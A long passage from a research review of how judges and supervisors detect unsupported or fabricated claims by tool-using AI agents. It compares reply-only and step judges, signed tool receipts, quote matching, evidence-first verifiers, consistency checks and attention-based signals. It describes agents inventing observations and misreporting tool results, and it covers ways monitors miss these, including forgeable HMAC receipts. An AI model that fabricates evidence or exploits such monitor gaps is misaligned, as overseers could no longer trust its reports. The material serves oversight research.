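In the first four rows, the reply is identical to the one in the fault-free run. The reply-only judge had a recall of 34% to 76% on these rows, but it flagged the fault-free counterparts just as often, so the recall is not evidence that it detected the faults. Its verdicts varied with the type of request. It flagged 13 of 17 fault-free runs that ended in a full refund, and none of the 50 in which the agent escalated because the return period had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Recall was highest for the skipped check and the ignored observation because these faults can occur only where a refund is due. The judge flagged 33% of all fault-free runs even though Mohammadi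 had instructed it not to treat the missing steps as a sign of failure.

The step judge flagged all 200 runs with these four faults and none of the 100 fault-free runs. With so few fault-free runs, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. At that upper limit, only 55% of the judge's flags would be correct if 5% of runs were faulty. The corresponding figure for the reply-only judge is 9%.

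Access to the steps was not enough by itself. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B read the same full runs under the same instructions and flagged 397 of the 400. Its recall was 99%, but its paired discrimination was −0.01. Judged by recall alone, it would rank above the 14-billion-parameter step judge, which had a recall of 86%.

The two larger judges differed in both their instructions and their views, so Mohammadi ran a second experiment that combined each view with each instruction. It included 141 fault-free runs so that every faulty run had a counterpart.

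| View | Instruction | Fault-free runs flagged | Δ when the reply is unchanged | Δ when the reply changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

Neither instruction helped a judge that saw only the reply find faults that left the reply unchanged. The −0.01 comes from one pair out of 200, in which the judge gave two different verdicts on the same prompt because the software running the model was not perfectly deterministic. The instruction did matter when the judge saw all the steps. When asked only about the reply, it still caught every refund made without an eligibility check or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented arguments and 6 of the 50 wrong tools.

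This experiment used a newer version of the software, and the reply-only judge's recall on the four hidden faults fell to between 20% and 26%. Its paired discrimination was zero both times, so the judge could not detect these faults in either case. A developer who tracked only recall would have wrongly concluded that the judge had become much worse at detecting them.

The unsupported claim is the fault most like the one in the bridge example, because the agent asserts something that no tool returned. Mohammadi added one of four invented sentences to the reply in each of 50 runs, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order." The step judge had the complete log and an instruction that the reply should assert only what the observations support, yet it caught only 9 of the 50. It caught all eight replies that added an apology with a 10-euro voucher, but only one of the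 42 that added one of the other three sentences. In one run with the cancelled subscription, the judge went through all six steps, found each of them correct, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. At least 11 of its explanations mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. A majority vote over three attempts did not help, because in 32 of the 42 cases that the vote missed, none of the attempts had flagged the run. This judge had the evidence but did not use it, like the judge in Reasoning Court, which almost never rejected an error that both agents shared.

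### From the support desk to document search

The proof applies to any view, including a reasoning-only supervisor's view of the bridge pair, but Mohammadi's percentages do not carry over to search agents. The support agent read short, structured records and no documents. The simulator had really returned every observation, and none of the faults involved the agent misreporting a tool result in its reasoning. The narrow view also showed less than a reasoning-only supervisor would see. Such a supervisor sees the agent's actions, so it could notice a repeated lookup or a missing eligibility check without reading any tool output.

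The faults were also tidier than those of a real agent. When Mohammadi had the Qwen model handle 60 requests itself, none of its replies matched the script's word for word. A rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all of them early stops. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these and 18 of the 47 runs the checker passed, while the step judge flagged 6 and 4 respectively. The reply-only judge did at least as well as the step judge, measured by the difference between its flag rates on faulty and passed runs. The sample is small, the checker cannot detect wrong tools or unsupported claims, and the same model acted and judged. Even so, we can't assume that most natural faults leave the agent's words unchanged.

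An experiment with health records is closer to the bridge example because it includes misreported observations. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used the same paired design for agents that look up patient data and order tests or drugs. Six open models judged 416 faulty runs, 60 of which cited a value that contradicted the record system's output. When the judges saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of fault-free runs. Their paired discrimination was −0.01 on faults that left the answer unchanged, as the proof requires, but it was also only 0.01 on faults that changed it.

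The proof for identical views does not cover that second result, because the two answers in each pair differed, but the bound for similar views helps explain it. More than half of the faults that changed the answer were misreported values, and a wrong potassium level usually looks like an ordinary one. A judge that sees the number without the record has little reason to suspect it, even though it differs from the number in the fault-free run. A supervisor has the same difficulty when a search agent writes 1923 but the page gives 1932.

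Ghafouri then gave the supervisor more information in stages. Adding the agent's tool calls, but not the responses, raised paired discrimination to between 0.46 and 0.49 on faults that left the answer unchanged. Many of these faults, such as a dose ten times too high, are visible in the calls themselves. Only the record system's responses helped detect misreported values, raising paired discrimination on these faults from about zero to about 0.63.

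Adding the agent's reasoning to the responses then lowered it by 0.18, to 0.45. As *Who Wrote This?* notes, extra text cannot in principle make the best possible classifier worse, since that classifier can ignore whatever is unhelpful. Actual judges evidently do not always ignore unhelpful text, possibly because a confident account by the agent makes a wrong value seem more credible. This counts against the first position, although the loss might be smaller with stronger models than the ones Ghafouri used.

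Neither experiment includes a judge that reads the agent's reasoning without the tool output. Mohammadi's judges saw either the reply alone or everything, and Ghafouri added the reasoning only after the responses. So neither experiment measures how well a reasoning-only supervisor does on the ordinary mistakes of a search agent.

### Faults that alter the agent's words

The strongest reply to the second position is that its central case may be uncommon. An empty result is a different input from a company's page, so the agent in the faulty bridge run might be vaguer about the page, leave out details it would normally mention, or contradict something it wrote earlier. Any such difference makes the total variation distance greater than zero and gives the supervisor something to detect. The proof does not limit how large the distance can be.

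Developers already rely on being able to check an agent's grounding without the retrieved evidence. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which audits hallucinations in industrial agents, includes a prompt that asks a judge to identify fabricated information. The judge receives the question, a characteristic answer, the agent's thinking and its final response, with no separate field for tool output. One error listed in the prompt is an agent that identifies a temperature of 32°C in its thinking and then outputs 52°C. The judge can catch this by comparing two parts of the agent's text. If the sensor had returned 32°C and the agent had written 52°C throughout, there would be no such contradiction. To catch the error, the judge would have to notice that 52°C was implausible or conflicted with the characteristic answer.

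### Judges with tools

The proof also does not apply to a supervisor that can gather its own information, and Mohammadi explicitly excludes judges that have tools, retrieval or access to the state of the environment. If the supervisor of the bridge agent repeats the search for the company's history, the result becomes part of its view. If the search again returns nothing for the faulty run but returns the company's page for the twin, the supervisor can distinguish two runs that previously looked identical, without being any more intelligent.

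A supervisor with tools does need to use them well, which is a separate skill. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that can act in the environment, and more reasoning did not reliably improve them. GPT-5-mini generally did better with medium reasoning effort than with low, but high effort brought no consistent further gain. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with thinking mode on than off.

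## The case for limited evidence checks, and how they work

The third position is that a few evidence checks, such as opening one source or looking up one log entry, give a supervisor most of the benefit of full access for much less work. A supervisor that can make these checks no longer depends entirely on the agent's account.

*Thinking Before Thinking* makes the general argument for checking before deciding. In it, a controller directs other agents, called workers, and chooses which of their results to build on. The controller works from a short written account of the run, but it can read the workers' full outputs in memory at any time. If a proof depends on an unverified lemma, the controller can reread the earlier argument or send a worker to check the lemma before deciding whether to continue. These checks use the same budget of model calls as the work itself, so the controller also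 has to judge which doubts are worth checking.

In the paper's experiments, this controller outscored a simpler one in all twelve comparisons, with average gains of 3.6 to 4.2 points depending on the benchmark. But the simpler controller used the accumulated history of the run to make its decisions, so it had evidence too, and the paper acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate the effect of access to memory. The tasks were proofs, puzzles, long reasoning problems and programming rather than searches, so the scores are weak evidence for checking retrieved sources in particular.

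A stronger argument is that a supervisor that simply follows a check has the same paired discrimination as the check, however convincing the agent's wording is. The check can be valuable even if it is far from perfect. For the earlier example of an agent that fabricates 500 of its 10,000 reports, a check that flags 90% of the fabrications and 2% of the grounded reports would catch 450 fabrications and raise 190 false alarms, so about 70% of its flags would be correct. With the same number of false alarms, a reasoning-only supervisor facing a total variation distance of 0.1 would catch at most 60 fabrications.

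### Testing whether an address exists

The simplest check is to test whether the web address an agent cites works, which requires neither the log nor a second model. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, requested the addresses cited by ten models and agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They counted an address as dead if the server did not respond or returned an error, except for one error code that websites often use to block automated visitors. They then looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the address as stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and as invented if it had none.

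By this measure, two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses. Eight search-augmented models, which search once instead of over many steps, invented 4.8%. The agents' figure mostly reflects Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which supplied nearly three quarters of their addresses and invented 13.3% of those, while OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%. All ten systems date from 2024 or 2025, so current rates may be quite different. Rao and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, but the figures could also be too high, because the archive is incomplete and a real page that it never copied counts as invented.

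A dead address with no archived copy is good evidence that something is wrong, but a live one proves only that a page exists. The agent may never have opened the page, or it may not support the claim. In the faulty bridge run, the agent refers to "the page" without giving an address, so the supervisor would first have to ask for one. An invented address for the company's history will probably fail the check, but the address of the company's real home page will pass. The twin will also pass, unless its page has gone offline since the agent read it. Because the check relies on the website and the archive, nobody can defeat it by editing the log.

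Agents can also run this check on their own citations. Rao and colleagues gave models a tool, urlhealth, that reports whether a URL is live, stale, probably invented or unclear. The share of dead URLs in the answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, 10% to 20% of the URLs remained unclear. In answers from the much smaller GPT-5-nano, 7.5% of URLs were still dead, because the model kept proposing ones that the tool had already flagged.

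This kind of repair hides the dead address, which was a warning sign for the supervisor. Replacing it with a live address improves the citation, but the claim is no better grounded unless the agent also reads the new page and revises the claim to fit it.

### Matching quotations word for word

A stricter supervisor can require the agent to support each reported observation with an exact quotation and the number of the tool call that returned it. A program then searches the recorded output of that call for the quoted words, ignoring differences in spacing, and the supervisor learns only whether they are there.

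This check keeps most of the advantages of a narrow view. The supervisor's context stays short, and the quotation is the only retrieved text it sees, so planted instructions are less likely to reach it. If the documents are private, the department that owns them could run the search and answer yes or no, though the supervisor would then have to trust that department.

The twin passes this check, but the faulty bridge run fails because no quotation can match an empty result. The check also helps when the agent misreads a page. Suppose the page gives a founding date of 1932 and the agent reports 1923. If the agent quotes the page as "founded in 1923", the program finds no match. If it quotes the page correctly but still concludes 1923, its own text contains the contradiction, so even a supervisor who sees only the reasoning can spot it.

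A match proves that the tool returned those words, but not that they support the claim. For example, the words "founded in 1923" also occur in the sentence "The firm is often wrongly said to have been founded in 1923." Requiring longer quotations would reduce this problem but not remove it. Evidence can also support a claim without stating it. If an agent infers the founding year from a fiftieth anniversary in 1973, it can quote the text about the anniversary, but the supervisor must then use that text to judge the inference. Quotations also wouldn't reveal that a tool had left out half of the rows in a table.

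There is little direct evidence on how well exact matching works. Rao and colleagues mention quotations that do not appear on the cited page as a separate kind of failure, but they did not count them. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) tested a looser comparison that flagged any claim whose meaning was not similar enough to the tool's output. It caught 52% of the errors Basu inserted and wrongly flagged 18% of the correct responses, often because they paraphrased the output. Requiring exact words avoids having to choose a similarity threshold, but it works only if agents reliably quote.

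### Receipts

Quotation matching depends on an accurate log. If the agent, or a person who controls it, can edit the log, they can add the missing company page afterwards. Receipts guard against this. In Basu's system, NabaOS, the agent's runtime (the program that carries out the model's tool calls) issues a receipt for each call. The receipt records an identifier, the tool's name, the time and duration, the number of results, and selected facts such as names, dates or prices.

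It also records a hash of the input and a hash of the output. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing a single character of the text produces a completely different code. Anyone who is later shown an output can therefore compute its hash and confirm that it is the one the tool returned. Finally, the runtime signs the receipt:

signature = HMAC(identifier | tool name | input hash | output hash | time, secret key).

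HMAC is a hash that also depends on a secret key. The runtime holds the key and the model never sees it, so the model cannot produce a valid signature for a call that did not happen. Basu states that the signature also protects the number of results, but the formula he prints omits both that number and the selected facts. Under this formula, someone could change them without invalidating the signature, and only a comparison with the output would reveal the change.

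When the model replies, it labels each claim as direct tool output, an inference, a statement that nothing was found, or one of three other types, and names the receipt that backs it. A program verifies the receipt and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts. In the faulty bridge run, the second search's receipt is genuine but records zero results, so a claim that presents 1923 as tool output should fail. If the agent names a receipt that does not exist, the lookup fails. The twin passes only if the runtime has extracted the founding year as a fact. NabaOS extracts facts from structured output using rules written for each tool, which is easier for an email search than for web page prose.

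Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated responses in four languages. He inserted errors of six types into 1,200 of them and left 600 correct.

| Inserted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Refers to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Claims that nothing was found when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| Changes a fact, such as a name or a price | 89.1% |
| Changes the number of results | 87.6% |
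| Presents an inference as direct tool output | 82.3% |
| Cites a source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the correct responses. Its detection rate is lowest for cited sources that the agent never fetched, because the system has to request the cited address itself, which can fail if the site blocks the request or the page has changed. The six types of error are equally common, so the overall detection rate should equal the average of the rates in the table, which is 87.2%. Basu reports 91%, so at least one of these figures must be slightly off. None of the six types exactly matches the error in the bridge run, where the tool returns nothing and the agent reports a result. Basu cautions that real errors may be subtler than the inserted ones.

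A signature from the runtime protects against a model that makes things up, but not against a company that wants to hide what its agent did, because the company controls the runtime and the key. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) gives the key to the service that answers the call. In its protocol, Sello, the search engine or database signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log designed to expose any later alteration. The service signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, which cannot produce new signatures. Basu's receipts use an HMAC key, which both signs and verifies, so anyone who can verify them can also forge them.

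Sello's receipts contain the type of action, its status, the time, and hashes of the input and output, but not the output itself. This would not be enough to tell the two bridge runs apart. A search that finds nothing still succeeds, so the status would probably be "success" in both. The output hashes would differ, but a hash does not reveal whether the output was empty. The supervisor would have to get the output from whoever runs the agent and then use the hash to confirm it is genuine.

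The owner also has to trust the service. A service that colludes with the agent's operator can sign false receipts, and an agent that makes no call leaves no receipt. The public log could withhold some of the owner's receipts, and the rest would still verify. Figuera measured the computing time, about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 to verify one, but not how many false claims the receipts help to catch. He acknowledges that no service issues receipts yet.

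*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) uses a separate program that runs between the agent and its tools and signs the receipts. This keeps the signing key out of the agent's process, although whoever controls the program can still forge receipts. In Maxwell's tests, the system rejected all 200 receipts he had altered. Matching receipts to what the agent wrote was much harder. On 60 live runs, the system caught 25 of 26 ungrounded claims but also flagged 13 of 34 sound ones. Six of these false alarms involved unrecognized tool names, and seven involved statements that an attempt had failed.

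Epistemic Guard would also miss the bridge error. It looks only for claims that the agent has changed something, such as saving a file or sending a message, and passes any reply without one, including "The page says it was founded in 1923."

A receipt shows only that a call returned certain content, no matter who signs it. If a company's page lists its founding year with the digits swapped, the receipt for that page is still valid. The receipt also doesn't show that the agent read the page correctly, so someone or something has to compare the claim with the content.

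### Claims that point to their evidence

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a verifier, Sauron, around that comparison. Sauron grades an agent's work against a list of criteria. A model called the investigator looks through the log and the final state of the agent's files in small portions, and submits what it finds as evidence atoms. Each atom has the form

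a = (x, t, ℓ),

where x is a claim, t is the type of evidence and ℓ is the locator.

A separate component then uses the locator to fetch the content from the original source. If the claim is about an exact value, a program compares it with the stored value. If the claim needs interpretation, another model, given only the claim and the cited passage, judges it. If there is nothing at the locator, the component rejects the claim and returns the reason to the investigator. The investigator can base a verdict only on claims that have passed.

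In one example, a user asks an agent to track the month's spending and update a savings report, and the agent replies that it has done so. The investigator finds an Amazon total of $1,147 in the saved report, then finds in the log that the account lookup returned $1,832.48. Both claims pass, and together they show that the agent failed the criterion that the two totals match. The investigator did not have to read all 51 log events to establish this.

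The separate model for interpretive claims is meant to avoid bias from the investigator's reasoning. Ghafouri's results suggest that such bias is a real concern, since his judges detected fewer misreported values when they saw the agent's reasoning as well as the evidence. The separate model sees only the claim and the passage, so the investigator's reasoning can't influence its judgment, though it can still misjudge whether the passage supports the claim.

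In the bridge example, the investigator might submit the claim that the second search returned a founding year of 1923, with a locator for its result. The component would fetch an empty result and reject the claim. In the twin run, it would find the year on the page and accept the claim. Acceptance establishes that the agent's report matches the log, but Sauron still has to trust the log. The component would also accept the claim if the page itself gave the wrong year.

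Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 pairs of runs by personal-assistant agents. They inserted a fault into one run in each pair and left the other clean. They compared Sauron with other verifiers that used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, including Autorubric, a judge that reads text, and Gandalf, an agent that inspects the final files.

| Verifier | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Δ |
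|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | +0.95 |
| Autorubric with the full log | 84% | 13% | +0.71 |
| Gandalf with the full log | 74% | 7% | +0.67 |
| Gandalf without the log | 52% | 43% | +0.09 |
| Autorubric with the response only | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |

Even with a strong model, the two verifiers did about as badly without the log as expected under the second position. Giving them the log accounted for most of the improvement, but Sauron still did considerably better. It leads Autorubric partly because it has access to the final files, which Autorubric lacks. Gandalf can inspect those files, but even with the full log it missed many cases in which the agent's claims contradicted the files.

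In further tests, Sauron did almost as well with small portions of the log as with all of it, which is probably the best evidence for the third position. It normally reads small portions and scores 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. With the whole log in its context, it scored only 0.01 higher, at three times the cost. Without the log, it scored 0.15 lower. Removing the independent check on claims lowered the score by 0.03 and the cost by 40%, so choosing what to read mattered more than verifying each claim.

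These results are limited because Sanayei and colleagues built both the verifier and the paired test, and because the tasks used simulated personal data rather than web documents. Sauron was also less accurate on real errors. On 117 recorded runs from the GAIA benchmark, it located 73% of the errors that annotators had marked, and identified both the location and type of only 44%. The other verifiers located 53% and 55%, but Sauron cost about twice as much as they did. A verifier may have to examine the entire log to confirm that a run contains no error of a certain type. Reading small portions of the log is enough to test a particular claim, but it saves much less when the supervisor has no particular claim in mind.

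### Combining checks into a verdict

A supervisor still has to combine the individual checks into a decision about the whole run, and some checks will have no result. If Sauron uses up its budget before settling a criterion, it marks the criterion as unmet. This prevents an agent from passing by default, but it also means that a grounded claim Sauron couldn't finish checking gets the same mark as a false one.

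Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, uses fixed rules instead of a judge. A reviewer first approves a contract that lists where the agent has to look, which documents it may use, and the date after which documents no longer count. A program then compares the log with the contract. GroundEval combines the score for the answer with a score for the path the agent took:

S = (wₐ · S_answer + wₚ · S_path) · (1 − v)²,

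where v is the rate at which the agent broke the rules on access and dates. When the question is whether something is missing, the path counts for 70% of the score and the answer for 30%, because an agent cannot justify a "no" unless it has searched in the right places.

In one case, an agent had to say whether anyone had created a certain page in the Confluence system on a particular day. It answered no without ever opening the page, which did exist. Two language models, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, scored the written response 0.90 and 0.85 without seeing the log. Kimi credited the agent with checking "all Confluence activity on that date". GroundEval scored the answer 0 and the path 0.273, for a total of 0.191.

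The contrast shows how convincing an unsupported "no" can be, but it overstates the value of the log. The zero comes from the correct answer stored in GroundEval, and only the 0.273 comes from the log. Flynt concludes from his case studies that this kind of failure is common, but he reports the judges' scores for only this one response.

For the bridge question, a contract could require the agent to open the company's history page, which would penalize the faulty run but not its twin. However, someone has to know which page that is before the agent starts. This is realistic for tasks that a company repeats every week, but not for open-ended web research. The rules also check only which documents the agent opened, not whether it reported them accurately. In another of Flynt's cases, the agent opened a ticket that listed the decisive message but never followed it up. Its path still scored 0.637,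 while its answer scored 0.062.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false claims from claims that nobody could check. The system breaks a run into a graph of claims and uses hashes to tie each claim about a tool call to the logged call, so it does not rely on the agent's summary of the call. Language models propose the checks, run them and review the results. Each check has one of four outcomes: the condition holds, the evidence refutes it, the available environment does not allow a test, or the check itself breaks down. Fixed rules turn these outcomes into a verdict, and no model can award a pass on its own.

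The possible verdicts, from weakest to strongest, include refuted, unverified, partial and verified. An intermediate claim c gets the weakest verdict in its line of support:

v(c) = min(v_own(c), min v(c′) over the claims c′ on which c depends),

where v_own(c) is the verdict from the checks on c alone. The final answer follows a different rule. The verifier works out what a correct result requires from the task itself, without seeing the agent's account. If the only support for the result comes from the log, the verdict is "unverified".

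In the bridge pair, these rules would keep groundedness separate from truth. In the faulty run, the empty result would refute the statement that the page gives 1923. The answer would not depend on that statement, so the verifier could still accept 1923 if an independent lookup confirmed it. In the twin run, the verifier would accept the agent's report of what the page says but abstain on the founding year until it had evidence from outside the log. A supervisor could then reward the agent for accurate reporting without vouching for the year.

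Sun and colleagues tested the system on programming tasks in a terminal, not on document search. For each task, it had to pick a successful run from five attempts. Among the 36 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, it picked a successful run on 30, compared with 24 for a verifier that used the same model but scored only the transcript. In two of the six misses, the system accepted a failed attempt because its checks relied on files the agent had left behind. In two others, it rejected the only successful attempt because it read a requirement too literally. In the last two, it could not run the decisive check.

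The system is also slow. When Sun and colleagues used it to check claims while an agent was still working, the runs took about ten times as long. Checks at this end of the range are therefore no longer a small addition to the agent's own work.

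## Which signs of an unsupported observation can be seen without the documents

The proof for identical views does not show how often an invented observation leaves some other trace that the supervisor can see. Researchers have proposed several such traces. A claim may be stronger than the agent's information allows, change when the agent repeats the run, or conflict with what the supervisor knows. The agent's network may behave differently when it invents something, or its confidence may not fit its evidence. Most of these signs come from work on predicting wrong answers, which are not the same as unsupported ones.

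### The necessity test

Suppose the bridge agent had skipped its second search and answered 1923. A supervisor could see that the claim is unsupported without knowing the true founding year, because nothing in the run rules out 1922 or 1932. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) turned this idea into a test that a program can run.

Let V be the information the agent has seen, with a marker wherever a value is missing. Let W(V) be the set of permitted values for the gap, and let g(w) be the correct answer if the missing value is w. The missing evidence is necessary if g(w) ≠ g(w′) for some w and w′ in W(V), meaning that the visible information is compatible with more than one answer. The rule is then

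T = 1 if the run is technically valid, the agent presents an answer as established, and the missing evidence is necessary; otherwise T = 0.

The program tries each permitted value in turn without using the real one, so a claim with T = 1 is unsupported even if it is correct.

Bronder's tasks present a table of five candidates. In one version, a candidate qualifies only if all their fields read YES, and the agent must either name the single candidate who qualifies or answer that the table doesn't establish one. In one case, Lucas has three YES fields, while Emma has two and a third marked as not supplied. Lucas is the correct answer only if Emma's missing field is NO, because if it is YES, both qualify. The instructions state that missing means unknown, not false, and allow one tool call to look the field up.

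Qwen3-32B, an open model, answered "Lucas" without making the call. It wrote in its reasoning that a YES for Emma would produce two qualifying candidates, but then excluded her because it could not confirm that she qualified. Bronder collected 512 first responses from this model and 512 from Gemma 4 31B.

| First responses | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Called the tool | 469 | 512 |
| Answered without calling it | 39 | 0 |
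| Ran out of output length | 4 | 0 |
| Made an unsupported claim (T = 1) | 33 (6.4%) | 0 |

The comparison does not establish that Gemma is more careful in general, because the two models had different prompt formats and Gemma ran with sampling settings chosen for Qwen. Chance also played a large part in Qwen's failures. Bronder gave Qwen each of 256 prompts twice. Of the 31 prompts that produced an unsupported claim, 29 did so on only one of the two attempts.

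An earlier experiment shows that the test differs from a check for truth. In 64 cases where a value that mattered was missing, Qwen made 21 unsupported claims, of which 10 were wrong and 11 were right by luck. When the program supplied the missing value in those 21 cases, the model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 right ones. A supervisor that only compared claims with the correct answers would have passed those 11 unsupported claims.

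The test needs a list of everything the missing evidence could be and a way to compute the correct answer for each possibility. Bronder's tables provide both by design. On the open web, the missing page could contain almost anything, and no program can work out the right answer for every possible page. A person can still apply the test informally when the gap is obvious, as with a founding year that nobody has looked up. Applying it takes judgment when the evidence is partial. For example, if the bridge's page described the builder as "still a young firm" in 1931, supervisors could disagree about which founding years remained possible.

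The supervisor also has to apply the necessity test to what the agent saw. In the bridge run, the agent did make the second search, but a supervisor that sees only the reasoning doesn't know what came back. Many years therefore seem possible in both the faulty run and the twin, and it would flag both. With the log, it would flag only the faulty run. The supervisor can thus apply the test without knowing the right answer, but it still needs the log unless the agent has plainly made no search at all.

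Even with the log, the rule does not catch a misread page. If the page gives 1932 and the agent reports 1923, the evidence allows only one answer, so nothing necessary is missing and T = 0.

### Agreement between repeated runs

An agent that makes up a founding year might make up a different one next time. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023 that *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) describes, uses this idea to detect hallucinations without any reference text: it samples several responses and treats disagreement between them as a warning. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, applied a similar idea to agents that search. For k runs on the same question x, the agreement score is the share of runs that give the most common answer:

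s(x) = maxₐ (number of runs that answer a) / k.

Mehta also counted how many different sequences of actions the runs contained. Four models answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times each, for 8,000 runs. When a model followed at most two different sequences on a question, its accuracy was 82% to 87%, depending on the model. When it followed four or more, its accuracy was 41% to 65%.

The best of these measures detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B in between. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the agents how confident they were worked much worse. On a set of 100 questions, their confidence ratings scored 0.48 to 0.55, while their consistency scored 0.65 to 0.74.

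Part of the link between consistency and accuracy comes from question difficulty, since models tend to be both inconsistent and wrong on hard questions. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link remained for three models but disappeared for Claude, which was consistent and correct on most questions.

This method cannot detect an error that every run shares. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, the runs were consistent but the most common answer was wrong. Such cases made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, so the method may work worst for the most consistent models. *Consistency Is Not Correction* also cites an audit by Ding, which found that agreement is least informative for overconfident frontier models. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) argues that measuring uncertainty cannot address errors that persist across prompts, which may require checks against outside knowledge.

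Disagreement between reports can also mislead. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave a commercial research agent the same open-ended question about cybersecurity ten times. They measured the overlap between any two reports by dividing the number of shared items by the number of distinct items in both. The median overlap was 0.12 for the people, organisations and other entities named in the reports. The overlap for citations was below 0.02, so two reports with 50 citations each would share at most one. Each report could still be faithful to its own sources, but a supervisor that treated disagreement as a sign of invention would have flagged all of them.

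In the bridge example, it would help to restart each run just after the second search. Rerunning the agent from the start would not separate the faulty run from its twin, because both begin with the same question. After the later restart, the agent in the twin would keep reading 1923 off the page, while in the faulty run it might give 1923 once and 1911 the next time. Somebody would need the recorded observations to restart the runs, but the supervisor would only have to compare the answers. If the agent half remembers 1923 from training, it may give the same year every time even in the faulty run. Mehta started every run from the question and scored the answers for correctness, so his figures do not measure how well agreement detects ungrounded reports.

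### What the supervisor already knows

A supervisor can sometimes reject a claim because it knows the subject. For example, it may remember the company's founding year, or notice that a steel bridge builder is unlikely to have been founded in 1623.

*Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents MetaRAG, an early system that uses a model's knowledge in this way. MetaRAG first compares the agent's answer with one from a separate expert model, and runs two further tests only if the answers differ by more than a set amount. In the first test, a language model judges whether it could answer the question reliably from its own knowledge. In the second, another model checks whether the retrieved documents contain enough to answer it. The tests are separate because either the model or the documents may contain an answer that the other lacks. The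 full system needs the log because the expert model and the second test both use the documents.

*Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) describes a more recent evaluation method, TRACE, which stores every tool output in an evidence bank and checks each of the agent's thoughts against it. If a thought relies on knowledge that is absent from the bank, TRACE counts it as a hallucination. A founding year that the agent remembered correctly would therefore fail this check, though it would pass a check against the supervisor's memory.

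A supervisor that judges from memory still treats both bridge runs alike. Even a supervisor with perfect knowledge could miss many unsupported claims, since it would have found fault with only 10 of Bronder's 21.

This sign is weakest for recent, obscure or private facts, which are the ones people most need search agents to find. Sethi and colleagues' experiment with failed tools used fictional records that no supervisor could have known. A supervisor could only have judged whether an invented account balance looked plausible, and there was no reason for it to look implausible.

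### Signals inside the agent's network

An agent can write the same words in two runs while the computation behind them differs. Current language models have components called attention heads, which determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. Lookback Lens, a method from 2024, compares how much attention each head gives to the supplied text with how much it gives to the words the model has already written. A simple classifier then uses these comparisons to predict whether the model is hallucinating.

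*INTRYGUE* (2026) notes that ordinary uncertainty scores don't account for how much the model used the retrieved text. Newer methods measure this more directly. *LUMINA* (2026) compares the model's predictions given relevant documents with its predictions given random ones, and combines this with an estimate of how much the model draws on its own knowledge. *CORTEX* (2026) compares the model's internal states with and without the reference text.

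Such signals could separate the bridge pair even though the text is identical, because the network's state depends on the result of the second search. In the twin, the heads can attend to "1923" on the company's page, but the faulty run has no such page. The proof for identical views does not apply because the supervisor's view now includes the network's state.

But attention to a page shows at most that the page influenced the answer. An agent that misreads 1932 as 1923 may attend to the right line throughout. An agent that ignores the page but remembers the correct date makes a claim that the page supports, although its lack of attention to the page would suggest otherwise. These signals could help show whether the evidence influenced the claim at all, which Abbas and colleagues needed a substitution experiment to determine.

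The supervisor also needs access to the agent's network, which commercial providers usually do not give. *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by running a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, and measuring how much its internal computation draws on the retrieved text and on stored knowledge. Classifiers trained on these measurements also worked on responses from GPT-4.1-mini, whose internals were not available. However, the small model has to read the retrieved text, so the method does not help a supervisor who cannot access that text.

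*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (Jia, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to score an answer without the documents, but the score is closer to a measure of truth than of grounding. Jia and colleagues recorded the size of each attention head's output, averaged over the words of the answer. They kept the heads whose outputs consistently differed between true and false answers to the same question in the TruthfulQA dataset, and trained a small network to turn these values into a risk score between 0 and 1. A true but unsupported founding year could therefore get a low risk score. On TruthfulQA pairs held back from training, the score reached an AUROC of 0.76. Jia and colleagues use it as part of a training reward and do not present it as a standalone detector.

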